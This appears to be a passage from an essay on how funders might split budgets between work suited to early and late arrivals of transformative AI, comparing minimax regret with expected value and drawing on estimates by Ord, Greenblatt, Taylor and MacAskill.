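|---|---|---|
| Expected value, p = 0.2 | 0% | 12% |
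| Expected value, p = 0.5 | 100% | 69% |
| Expected value, p = 0.6 | 100% | 84% |
| Minimax regret | 60% | 58% |

The minimax-regret share hardly moves, but the largest regret falls from 3.6 to about 2.1. The expected-value split changes far more. A funder with a best guess of 0.5 now keeps 31% for long-horizon work without any special rule for uncertainty. The jump at 0.4 also disappears. At that probability the best split is exactly half and half, and a small revision of the forecast moves the budget by only a few percentage points.

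A wrong forecast also causes a much smaller loss with diminishing returns than with proportional payoffs. If the funder spends 69% on early-date work because of a forecast of 0.5, and the right figure is 0.2, the loss is about 0.97 instead of 3.0. The minimax-regret budget would lose about 0.65 in that case, and less than 0.04 if 0.5 was right. The two rules therefore lead a funder with this forecast to similar budgets, and choosing between them matters much less.

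A funder can therefore hedge without a new decision rule. Before adopting minimax regret to justify a mixed budget, they should find out how quickly the returns to each kind of work diminish. If returns diminish quickly, maximizing expected value already leads to a mixed budget.

The square root is convenient, but it exaggerates the case for splitting the budget. It makes the first pound in each field so valuable that maximising expected value always means funding both. With a gentler curve, a funder who is confident of one date would spend everything on work suited to that date. Diminishing returns also depend on the total money in a field, whoever provides it. A donor who supplies 1% of that total has almost no effect on the value of the next grant, and should usually give the whole sum to whichever kind of work other donors have neglected. Only a funder large enough to change the overall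 balance has this reason to split.

Anderson and Zachary report a result by Shapiro and Kleywegt that a minimax solution is also the best choice in expectation for some set of probabilities if the options form a continuous range and returns do not increase. The square-root example meets both conditions. A funder who uses minimax regret there to avoid choosing a probability arrives at the same 58% share that expected value would recommend at p = 0.44.

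### When the options are indivisible

Some choices do not allow a split. A small foundation may have to hire either a lobbyist for an urgent law or a professor to found a research field, and half of either would be useless. With the original payoffs and only the two extremes available, the largest regret is 6 for early-date work and 9 for long-horizon work, so minimax regret picks early-date work. With two indivisible options and two dates, minimax regret always picks the option with the higher average payoff, which here is early-date work because 10 + 2 is more than 1 + 8. In such cases it therefore agrees with expected value at p = 0.5, even though it takes no probabilities as input.

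Now somebody proposes a third project, which would be worth nothing if AI is early but 14 if it is late.

| Option | Payoff if early | Payoff if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-date work | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Long-horizon work | 1 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| New project | 0 | 14 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The new project raises the best payoff for a late date from 8 to 14, so both of the original options now have 6 more regret if AI is late. This doubles the largest regret for early-date work, from 6 to 12, but the largest regret for long-horizon work is still 9 because it comes from an early date. The minimax regret choice therefore changes from early-date work to long-horizon work, even though the new project is not chosen and the payoffs of the two original options have not changed.

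Most people find this strange. It is like a diner switching from fish to chicken on hearing that the kitchen also has steak. It violates a principle that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, where "irrelevant" means only that the chooser does not pick the option. The new project is irrelevant only in this sense, since its expected value at p = 0.5 is 7, the highest of the three.

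Long-horizon work, the new choice, no longer has the highest expected value at any probability p of an early date. It still beats early-date work when p is below 0.4, but the new project beats it whenever p is below about 0.86, and early-date work beats it when p is above 0.4. Anderson and Zachary give another example in which minimax regret picks an option that no set of probabilities would support. A funder who treats the rule as a cautious version of expected value could therefore choose a project that expected value would not favor on any forecast.

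The same paper proves that if an option is the single best one in at least one scenario, somebody can always make minimax regret select it by adding another option with suitable payoffs. An applicant who wanted the foundation to hire the professor could therefore submit a decoy proposal that promises a great deal for 2070 and nothing for 2030. Anderson and Zachary worry about this kind of manipulation because public bodies use the rule to choose between competing firms' projects, as planners of Britain's electricity network do. A variant that compares each option with the median result in a scenario, instead of the best one, is less sensitive to a decoy with extreme payoffs.

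Splitting the budget removes the difficulty only in some cases. In the case above, a funder who can divide the money would give the new project about 55% and early-date work the rest, so the new project is no longer an unchosen alternative. But if the new project were worth 11 when AI is late and did harm, worth −4, when AI is early, minimax regret would give it no money, yet its presence would still cut the early-date share from 60% to 40%.

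Anderson and Zachary also show that the answer can depend on whether planners judge projects separately or together. In their example, two identical projects each pass the minimax-regret test alone, but only one passes when planners consider them jointly. The same happens in the two-date example. If the funder divides the budget into ten equal grants and decides on each in isolation, all ten go to early-date work, which has a regret of 0.6 against 0.9 for long-horizon work. If the funder decides on them together, six go to early-date work and four to long-horizon work. A foundation that wants this hedge has to apply the rule to its whole portfolio rather than grant by grant.

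### Sensitivity to the stakes and to the list of futures

Some people who work on AI risk believe actions matter far more just before a transformation than in ordinary times, because they could affect everything that follows. Suppose the funder accepts this and multiplies both early payoffs by ten, to 100 for early-date work and 10 for long-horizon work. The regrets become 90(1 − x) and 6x, and the minimax-regret share of early-date work rises from 60% to 90/96, or about 94%.

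The break-even probability falls to about 6%, so expected value also favours early-date work for every forecast from 20% to 60%. The two rules disagree when an early date is very unlikely. If its probability is one in a thousand, expected value puts the whole budget into long-horizon work, while minimax regret keeps 94% in early-date work. An unlikely future with high stakes can determine the budget under minimax regret because the rule does not take probabilities into account.

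Maximin shifts the budget the other way and spends nothing on early-date work, because after the multiplication the late date has the lower payoff under every budget. Puppe and Schlag (2006) studied the objection that maximin depends only on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. They found that Milnor's original axioms still lead to maximin if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. If some states are always worse than all the others, the axioms also allow a rule that ignores those bad states. In the altered example the ranges do not overlap, since the late payoffs run from 2 to 8 and the early ones from 10 to 100. The axioms therefore also allow ignoring the late date and planning only for the early one.

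The result also depends on which futures the funder includes. Suppose the funder adds an even later date, at which long-horizon work is worth 12 and early-date work is still worth 2. The largest regret from a late arrival is now 10x, and the early-date share falls to 9/19, or about 47%. The original late date no longer affects the result. Anderson and Zachary prove that this is typical when the regret functions are reasonably well behaved. If a decision has n adjustable quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax answer. A budget with one adjustable share therefore depends on at most two scenarios, however many the funder includes.

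They conclude that minimax rules often replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. This objection is serious for AI, because the evidence doesn't show where a list of possible dates should stop. A forecaster who is unsure about an extreme date can give it a low probability, but a funder using minimax regret has to either leave the date out or include it without any discount for being unlikely.

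### The argument over the axioms

The statistician Herman Chernoff made the best-known objection to minimax regret in 1954. As Manski recounts in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Chernoff described a rule that selects one of four strategies, but selects a different one when one of the unselected strategies is removed. He considered this "very serious" and thought that an undesirable strategy should not influence the choice among the rest. Manski points out that Chernoff reported his own intuitions and gave no further argument. Some modern decision theorists, including Ken Binmore, agree with Chernoff.

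According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Hurwicz took his axioms from an earlier discussion paper by Chernoff, and Hurwicz and the economist Kenneth Arrow also cited Milnor's comparison of the rules. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) states Chernoff's principle as an axiom called row adjunction. Minimax regret violates this axiom, under which adding a row to the table may change a rule's choice to the new row but not to any other.

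Maximin satisfies row adjunction but violates another axiom on the same slides, bonus invariance, which requires that adding a constant to every payoff in one state not change the choice. Suppose a donor promises the funder a gift worth 5 if AI comes early, however the funder divides the budget. The gift gives no reason to spend differently, and the early-date share under minimax regret stays at 60%. Under maximin, that share falls from 47% to 13%, because the gift raises every payoff in the early state. The Hurwicz rule, which mixes the best and worst payoffs, violates the same axiom. A funder who rejects minimax regret because of Chernoff's objection would therefore still violate a reasonable axiom by switching to maximin.

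Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight desirable properties for a decision rule and noted that no commonly used rule has all of them. An iterated form of minimax regret has all eight, but only in decision problems that meet certain conditions. Nordbrock gave examples to show that those conditions are necessary.

Small changes to minimax regret also cannot stop unchosen options from influencing the decision, unless they make the rule equivalent to maximising expected value. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any rule that depends only on regrets, never prefers larger ones, changes smoothly and satisfies the independence principle is equivalent to maximising expected value for some set of probabilities. A funder who likes regret therefore has to choose between tolerating the influence of unchosen options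 and returning to probabilities.

Leonard Savage, who introduced minimax regret, was mainly concerned with the faults of maximin. He called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and said it could lead someone to ignore any amount of relevant evidence. Manski later confirmed this for medical trials, where a planner using maximin ignores the results, while one using minimax regret usually comes close to choosing the treatment that did best. Slides from cemmap, a British research centre for econometrics, note that Savage insisted minimax regret was not ultra-pessimistic. His defence helps less with AI dates. A trial can change the minimax regret choice because it provides data about the treatments, but in the two-date example a forecast changes neither the maximin choice nor the minimax regret choice unless it rules out one of the dates completely. By 1954 Savage had produced a set of axioms that lead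 to expected value.

Other defenders question whether the independence principle should carry so much weight. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that such axioms are not a sufficient basis for judging a rule and that the context of the decision matters. Manski replies that violating an axiom is harmful only if it leads to worse results. He notes that when minimax regret gives a single answer, no other available option is at least as good in every state and better in some. This is true in the example with the new project, since neither alternative beats long-horizon work at both dates. But the assurance is weak, because a lottery with a 10% chance of early-date work and a 90% chance of the new project would have the same average payoff as long-horizon work if AI is early (1) and a higher one if it is late (12.8 compared with 8).

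Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats the failures of independence as a sign that the person choosing faces ambiguity, which is uncertainty without known probabilities. On this view, a funder whose choice changes when a project they don't choose is added is showing a lack of confidence in any single forecast, not simply making a mistake. Stoye also replaces independence with weaker requirements that minimax regret satisfies. One of these, as Anderson and Zachary explain, is that adding an option that doesn't beat the best existing option in any scenario cannot change the decision, unless the rule selects the new option itself. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a similar condition for alternatives that are never strictly the best.

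Under this weaker condition, a decoy can change the choice between the original two projects only if it promises a better result than either of them at some date. A new project worth 0 if AI is early and 7 if it is late could not have done so, because long-horizon work already offers 8 for a late date. The project worth 14 could, because it raised the best result available for that date. The funder therefore need only check whether proposals of this kind could deliver what they promise. If the project worth 14 is feasible, more is at stake in a late arrival than the funder thought, and some change of plan may be reasonable. A change that favours long-horizon work is harder to defend, because that work captures none of the newly discovered benefit.

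Manski argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that when no option is best in every state, nobody can show that a policy is optimal, only that it is reasonable by some stated criterion. He does not claim that minimax regret gives the correct answer. A funder who adopts the 60% split can defend it as reasonable in this sense by publishing the payoffs and the full list of options and dates, and by recalculating the split with each unchosen option left out.

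## Bed nets, farm-animal campaigns and books: what an early date does to their value

The 60% split in the two-date example comes entirely from four invented payoffs. A real funder would have to estimate how much good each project does, in a unit that applies to all of them, and how that good would change if transformative AI arrived before the project had produced all its benefits.

To accompany a new fund that divides donations between causes, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2026) published a model that puts malaria nets, campaigns for cage-free hens and grants for AI policy on one scale. The model counts years of life saved, illness averted and income gained for health projects, years of suffering avoided for animal projects, and expected years of life saved for projects against global catastrophes. It then uses moral weights to convert everything into years of human life.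 How many hen-years equal one human year is a moral judgement that donors will dispute. But the model also sorts each fund's benefits into six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and a funder considering two possible arrival dates for transformative AI needs that information.

One simple way to turn it into payoffs is to count the benefits that come before the transformation in full and multiply the later ones by a factor k:

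payoff = benefits before AI arrives + k × benefits after AI arrives

The factor k is 0 if the transformation makes the remaining benefits worthless, 1 if it does not change them, and above 1 if it increases them. Much of the dispute over what AI means for other charitable work is about the value of k.

### Three arguments for writing off other causes

Some effective altruists now believe that AI makes work on almost any other problem pointless. Hayley Clatterbuck and her colleagues at Rethink Priorities examined three arguments for this view and doubted all of them.

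The optimistic argument is that a superintelligent AI with good aims would eradicate malaria and end factory farming, so funding that work now is a waste. Clatterbuck's team replies that more intelligence often wouldn't remove the obstacle. Excellent HIV drugs exist, but political changes in the United States have removed money and infrastructure for delivering them. The team suggests asking how many technical, economic, legal and cultural obstacles a project faces, and whether anybody will use AI to keep them in place. No industry profits from malaria, but meat companies profit heavily from factory farming and will have AI too. An AI that served the preferences people show when they shop might even expand factory farming.

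The team also argued that cultured meat would take years to scale up. A reader answered that AI could design efficient production from the start, and that investors could build many plants in parallel, perhaps within a couple of years. Clatterbuck conceded this. She thinks the main barriers are legal and social, but adds that very cheap substitutes might change the culture quickly. Today's substitutes are rarely much cheaper than meat, so shoppers' reluctance to buy them is poor evidence of how they would respond to a far lower price.

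A pessimistic argument for the same conclusion is that nothing else will have mattered if misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims that conflict with human interests, kills everyone. Clatterbuck's team points out that a nuclear war would also undo most of what charities do, yet few people want to suspend all other work until that danger has passed. In his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI, figures he has since revised slightly. With a risk of 1 in 10, other work keeps about 90% of its later value. Someone who puts the risk at 80% would expect it to keep only 20%, so this reply will not persuade them. Some bad outcomes would leave people alive, though, and a risk of permanent dictatorship would make work that prevents one more valuable.

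Another argument is that AI will change politics, markets and technology so much that present plans will stop making sense, so donors should save their money until conditions settle. The team replies that some knowledge would still be useful, such as what makes chickens suffer, and that a field which stops work loses the people who would know what to do afterwards. Much of today's AI safety work could become obsolete in the same way.

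The team also suggests that if AI is as likely to help a project as to hinder it, the two effects cancel out and the present plan is still the best choice. This is less convincing, because obsolescence mostly lowers a project's value. If McDonald's has promised to buy only cage-free eggs, a transformed economy could make the promise lapse or the company disappear, but there are fewer obvious ways it could make the promise much more valuable.

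All of these arguments are stronger if the transformation is a single event that decides everything after it. Clatterbuck's team notes that in 1951 Bertrand Russell expected human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable. None of these happened, and predictions of a sudden, complete transformation by AI could fail in the same way.

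### Projects by how soon they pay

The next table applies the formula to four projects, using invented figures. The funder pays at the start of 2027, and early AI arrives at the end of 2030. Each project is worth 10 if AI does not interfere, so the table shows how much of its value each project keeps, not which project is best.

| Project | Benefits without AI | k | Payoff if early | Payoff if late | Expected value, p = 0.2 | Expected value, p = 0.6 |
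|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 10 in total, 2027–2029 | Any | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hen-welfare campaign | 1 a year, 2029–2038 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| Book | 1 a year, 2032–2041 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Limits on bioweapon ingredients | 1 a year, 2028–2037 | 3 | 24 | 10 | 12.8 | 18.4 |

Insecticide-treated nets last about three years. A net bought now will provide most of its protection by 2030, so its buyer doesn't need a view on AI in 2040. This makes it more defensible for Coefficient Giving to fund such programmes through 2028 without mentioning AI dates.

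In the table, a net's benefit is counted when it prevents a death. Rethink Priorities counts years of life, and a child whom a net saves in 2028 would live most of those years after an early transformation. The value of nets is therefore not reduced by the prospect that AI will soon cure malaria or that plans will become obsolete, but it is reduced by the possibility that AI kills everyone. For someone who gives that a one in ten chance, nets lose up to a tenth of their value.

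It is harder to say how an early date changes the value of farm-animal campaigns. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* advises setting k at roughly zero and, if AI is near, preferring tactics that work fast, such as corporate campaigns for immediate reforms and the Shrimp Welfare Project's work with farmers on more humane slaughter. It ranks laws that take years to pass much lower.

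Clatterbuck's team gives reasons to think that AI will not quickly change the laws and habits behind factory farming. This supports a higher k only up to a point, because factory farming could persist after the transformation even if a promise a company made in 2028 no longer binds anyone. One estimate of the value of Anima International's campaigns in Poland assumed that companies' commitments would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. A rough correction for AI, which the people who proposed it consider oversimplified, cut this to 9 years. If the benefit to animals is about the same each year, the campaigns lose about three quarters of their value.

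Some work becomes more valuable if transformative AI arrives early. Clatterbuck gives the example of making it harder to buy the ingredients of biological weapons. At present this is a good bet but not a great one, because a lack of knowledge is the main thing stopping most would-be attackers. If AI supplies the knowledge, the ingredients become the main obstacle, and limits on them are worth much more. She says the same of efforts to outlaw a farming technology that AI would otherwise make more harmful. In the two-date example, both count as early-date work, although neither is work on AI itself. A funder who sorts grants into "AI" and "everything else" would wrongly group them with late-date work.

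### Outweighed without being undercut

One reader thought that Clatterbuck's team had answered the wrong argument. The reader wrote that the usual reason for favouring AI work is that AI matters so much that improving its course is worth more than nearly any other work, even if the other work keeps its full value.

An early date can increase a funder's regret over buying nets without making the nets less valuable. Suppose nets are worth 10 at either date, while a grant for AI safety is worth 100 if AI is early and 10 if it is late. If AI is early, a funder who bought nets has a regret of 90, and evidence that the nets' benefits arrive in time does not reduce that figure. Clatterbuck accepts that if AI work always outweighs other work, it hardly matters whether AI also makes the other work less valuable. She doubts that it always does, since there may be very large opportunities in factory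 farming or climate change that AI will not affect much. She adds that a donor should consider where other people's money is going. Her team did not set out to compare the causes overall, so the objection stands until somebody makes that comparison.

Another reader proposed a compromise, in which AI lowers the expected value of other causes by perhaps 50–90% without destroying it. The formula shows what such a figure would require. If all of a project's benefits come after the early date and before the late one, the share of its value that it keeps is

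1 − p(1 − k)

Even if k is zero, a 0.6 probability of an early date reduces the value by only 60%. A 90% loss would require either a 90% chance of an early date or a good chance that AI arrives between the two dates and cuts the benefits short. The correction for the Polish campaigns in effect assumes the second. The lower end of the reader's range is plausible for slow projects, but neither end fits bed nets.

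Clatterbuck rejected the compromise for a similar reason. She agreed that the prospect of AI solving a problem can substantially reduce a project's value, but AI can also raise the stakes, and she did not want to replace one blanket rule with a milder one. Her own organisation, Rethink Priorities, nevertheless uses a blanket figure in its tool for donors. The tool's AI slider runs from 0%, which makes no adjustment, to 100%, which gives value only to AI work. The chief executive settled on 40% after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. He calls the number an approximation, hopes to replace it with a proper survey, and says that changing it does not dramatically alter the model's current results. The model already sorts benefits by period, so a discount that grows with the delay would use that information better.

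### A book that may come out too late

After *The Precipice*, Ord thought for a time that AI was too close for him to write another book, but he explains in an essay for Forethought why he changed his mind. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for readers. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern.

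The calculation treats the book as worthless if AI arrives within the five years and fully valuable if it arrives just after. But books influence people for a long time, and Ord still meets people who took up work on major risks because of *The Precipice*. Suppose the new book's influence is spread evenly between five and twelve years after he starts. Ord's median arrival date is 2038, so the chance that AI has not yet arrived falls from 80% to about 50% over that period. If it falls steadily, the book keeps about 65% of its value, which is still a smaller loss than many people would guess.

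A loss of this size matters only if it changes which project is best. Let V be the value of the slow project if it finishes in time and S the value of the best fast alternative. The slow project has the higher expected value when (1 − p)V is greater than S, or

V / S > 1 / (1 − p)

The book has to be 1.25 times as valuable as the alternative if p is 0.2, and 2.5 times as valuable if p is 0.6. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI, because the best option is often several times better than the second best. He offers no data for this.

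On the other side, he says that AI safety and governance get less attention now than they probably will later, so direct work on them is worth more today, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If this lack of attention doubles the value of the fast alternative, the book has to be 2.5 times as valuable at p = 0.2 and five times as valuable at p = 0.6.

The main argument for slow work is that some of it compounds. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord credits them with thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. Ten years ago he did not know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. Both examples were chosen in hindsight because they succeeded, and a fair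 average would include the movements and research fields that failed. Their founders also had more than ten years before any transformation. On Ord's own forecast, a founder today has only about an even chance of getting that long.

### Do early scenarios offer more leverage?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed with much of Ord's essay but thought that most people should still concentrate on early dates. This is partly because his forecast is earlier than Ord's, with a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The rest of his reasoning would apply even on Ord's forecast.

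Greenblatt thinks a given amount of work achieves more if AI comes soon. Fewer people are working on that case, the world will have changed less by then, and the danger will be greater, which he thinks gives most interventions more to achieve. He also expects people to think more clearly about the near future. He believes that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at a late date transfers less well to an early arrival.

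Each of these claims changes one of the values in the two-date example. In that example, early-date work is worth 10 if AI arrives early and 2 if it arrives late, while long-horizon work is worth 1 if AI arrives early and 8 if it arrives late. The sizes of the changes below are invented.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability | Minimax-regret share of early-date work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 60% |
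| Leverage doubles both payoffs if AI is early | 0.25 | 75% |
| Early-date work is worth 5 if AI is late | 0.25 | 75% |
| Both of these changes | 0.14 | 86% |
| Long-horizon work is worth 4 if AI is early | 0.50 | 50% |

If Greenblatt is right about both leverage and transfer, early-date work has the higher expected value on every forecast from 0.2 to 0.6, so the disagreement between forecasters doesn't affect the choice. If Greenblatt is right about only one, someone who accepts Ord's 0.2 should still choose long-horizon work.

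Both claims have critics. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the claim about leverage. On transfer, one reader objected that Anthropic and other AI companies use the possibility of an early date to justify pushing AI forward, which does harm if the date turns out to be late. If early-date work were worth −2 in the late case, the break-even probability would rise to about 0.53. A negative value fits spending on AI companies much better than it fits a campaign for a safety law.

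The last row of the table reflects Nesov's (2025) argument in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that research humans could not make practical for decades may still be worth starting, because AI systems could take it over. The better people already understand the subject, the better they can direct those systems, so partial progress has value even if AI comes soon. Nesov has in mind theoretical subjects such as decision theory. The argument gives little support to slow projects such as political movements, which AI cannot simply finish from notes.

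Greenblatt takes one counterargument seriously. Perhaps much of the work should go towards making a good future better, beyond preventing a disaster, and such work may have more leverage if AI arrives late. He does not currently accept either claim but says he is very uncertain.

### One donor and the whole field

A target such as 60% early-date work can apply to one donor's budget or to all donors' combined spending, and the two readings can lead to very different grants. Suppose other donors have already put 100 million pounds into a field, 80% of it into early-date work, and a new donor with one million pounds agrees that the right share is 60%. Applying the target to their own budget, the new donor would give 600,000 pounds to early-date work, which is already over target. A donor who cares about the result for the world would give the whole million to long-horizon work.

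The same holds for any gift up to about 33 million pounds, which would bring the early-date share down to 60%. A donor with 50 million pounds would give 40 million to long-horizon work and 10 million to early-date work. A small donor who maximises expected value can make the same choice, since the early-date share under that rule with diminishing returns is 69%, also below 80%.

The same reasoning applies to careers. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney leans towards planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, which for Ord would be around 2033, but wants people to specialise in different dates. Staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus on very early dates and school pupils on later ones, even if they all hold the same forecast, because the pupils will have little influence before 2030.

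A donor rarely knows how the field currently divides its resources between early and late dates. Ord suspects that people working on AI risk lean too far towards early dates, but he says he is unsure because the full portfolio is hard to see. One reader of his essay thinks they don't hedge well even against an early date. The reader says that researchers who study problems other than keeping AI under human control rarely ask how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon. A count of grants by subject would still class this research as preparation for an early date, merely because it concerns AI.

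Donors can also overcorrect. If five donors with 20 million pounds each see that the early-date share is 80%, and all of them give everything to long-horizon work, the share falls to 40%, which is as far below the target as 80% was above it. They can avoid this by announcing their grants in advance or by giving in turn.

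## Estimates of what safety work is worth in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Greenblatt claims that work achieves more if AI comes soon. In the January 2026 research note that disputes this, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill of Forethought tried to break the claim into parts and estimate them. They compared scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Full automation of AI research is a narrower event than transformative AI, and even the last date falls well before 2070.

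If transformative AI arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very probably build it first, governments will have adopted little AI, and there will be no binding international agreement. If it arrives in 2035, China has a substantial chance of leading, especially if it can make its own chips. If it arrives in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead, and AI will probably improve more slowly after AI research is automated than it would with an earlier arrival.

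Detailed plans that rely on existing safety techniques are most useful if transformative AI arrives in 2027. Outreach to school pupils, support for candidates for junior political offices and strengthening the AI safety field in China all need more time to have an effect.

### Two kinds of impact

Taylor and MacAskill use "leverage" for the expected impact of a strategy if AI arrives at a given date. They leave the probability of that date as a separate question. Their scale runs from 0, the value of a future in which AI takes over, to 1, the best achievable future. Let P be the chance of avoiding a takeover and K the value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript b marks the baseline without the funder's efforts, and x marks the result with them. The formula, from a footnote to Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a newsletter version of the note, is

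gain = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first part is takeover impact, the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. The second is trajectory impact, the increase in that value multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Suppose a grant raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 80% to 81%, and a future without takeover is worth 0.27. The gain is 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027. A grant that left the chance at 80% but raised the value from 0.27 to 0.28 would gain 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008.

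Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if the future is likely to go badly for some other reason, and that likelihood may depend on when transformative AI arrives. Arguments for concentrating on early arrival dates are usually based only on how much safety work reduces the risk of takeover.

### Multiplying four guesses

To estimate K, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from the chance that it turns out close to the best possible. They then multiply four probabilities. Each assumes that there has been no AI takeover and that the earlier steps have gone well:

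1. No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of almost all the world's resources.
2. No other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers, ruins the future.
3. Enough people with influence have values that would lead to a very good future after careful reflection.
4. That reflection succeeds, and groups with different values manage to strike bargains instead of blocking or threatening each other.

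A fifth factor is the chance of a near-best future once all this has gone right. Taylor and MacAskill had no strong view on how it varies, so they set it to 1 for every date. In the table, Taylor's figure comes first in each cell and MacAskill's second.

| Probability | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
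| Good enough values | 57%, 16.0% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Reflection and bargaining succeed | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future (K) | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

Taylor's reasoning for the first row shows why the middle date does best. If the date is 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over all other countries, with a 22% risk that a small group then seizes power there. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, with a risk of about 50%. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. If the date is 2035, the American coup risk falls to 10%, because progress is slower and institutions are better prepared. It is lower still if the date is 2045, but China's chance of a decisive lead rises to 50%, which more than offsets the improvement.

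MacAskill's values are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because of the third row. He gives some weight to the view that only people who already have some sympathy for utilitarianism would count as having good enough values. This is an ethical disagreement that evidence about AI will not settle. It can affect the choice of date because it does not lower every value in quite the same proportion. Taylor values the 2045 future a third less than the 2027 one, while MacAskill values them almost equally.

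Taylor's inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.157 rather than the published 0.14. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, several of which she calls "illegible guesses". Before the exercise, she and MacAskill expected the latest dates to have the most valuable futures. Afterwards they favoured 2035, but warned that a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They consider the numbers less important than the general point that the value of the saved future matters.

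### From the estimates to a choice of date

The figures for K are equivalent to leverage over takeover risk only if a funder can reduce that risk by the same amount at each date. Assume this for now. The note does not estimate how much a strategy achieves if AI arrives at a date it was not built for, so assume also, purely for illustration, that it achieves a third as much as the right strategy would. On Taylor's figures, the payoffs are then:

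| Strategy built for | AI in 2027 | AI in 2035 | AI in 2045 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 2035 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 2045 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Preparing for the date with the highest product of probability and K gives the highest expected value. Preparing for 2035 beats preparing for 2027 unless 2027 is more than about 1.29 times as likely as 2035 on Taylor's figures (0.27/0.21), or about 1.54 times as likely on MacAskill's. The assumed third does not affect these thresholds, because every mismatch loses the same fraction.

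Forecasters disagree enough to fall on both sides of the thresholds. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027, and named 2028 and 2029 as the alternatives. If those two years count towards the 2027 scenario, the closest of the three, his forecast easily passes both thresholds. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. His forecasts translate roughly to probabilities of 0.2 for 2027, 0.3 for 2035 and 0.5 for 2045. With those probabilities, 2035 has the highest expected value on Taylor's figures, and 2045 has the highest on MacAskill's, by a small margin.

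A funder also cannot fully check the evidence behind the recent shift towards 2027. The largest single influence on Lifland and colleagues was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up.

Minimax regret, which limits the largest shortfall from the best result available, avoids these probabilities. For a budget that the funder cannot divide, it picks 2035 on both sets of figures. The largest regret on MacAskill's is about 0.029 for 2035 and 0.045 for either other date. If the funder can divide the budget and results are proportional to money, the regret at each date is

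regret = ⅔ × K × (1 − share of the budget for that date)

With Taylor's figures, making the three regrets equal gives shares of 39% for 2027, 53% for 2035 and 8% for 2045. With MacAskill's figures, the shares are 25%, 52% and 23%. Using a fraction other than one third would give the same shares, as long as it applied to every mismatch.

### How far the payoffs move the answer

Both sets of figures give 2035 about half the budget, but they differ by a factor of almost three on 2045, and modest changes to the payoffs alter the rest. The table shows the minimax regret allocation after several such changes.

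| Payoffs | K or leverage in 2027, 2035, 2045 | Undivided budget | Divided budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, as published | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 2035 | 39%, 53%, 8% |
| Taylor, with the 2045 product corrected | 0.21, 0.27, 0.157 | 2035 | 36%, 50%, 14% |
| MacAskill, as published | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 | 2035 | 25%, 52%, 23% |
| Taylor, with three of the 2027 guesses raised | 0.277, 0.275, 0.14 | 2027 | 50%, 49%, 1% |
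| Taylor, with 1.5 times the risk reduction in 2027 | 0.315, 0.27, 0.14 | 2027 | 54%, 46%, 0% |
| Taylor, with multipliers of 3, 1 and ⅓ | 0.63, 0.27, 0.047 | 2027 | 70%, 30%, 0% |

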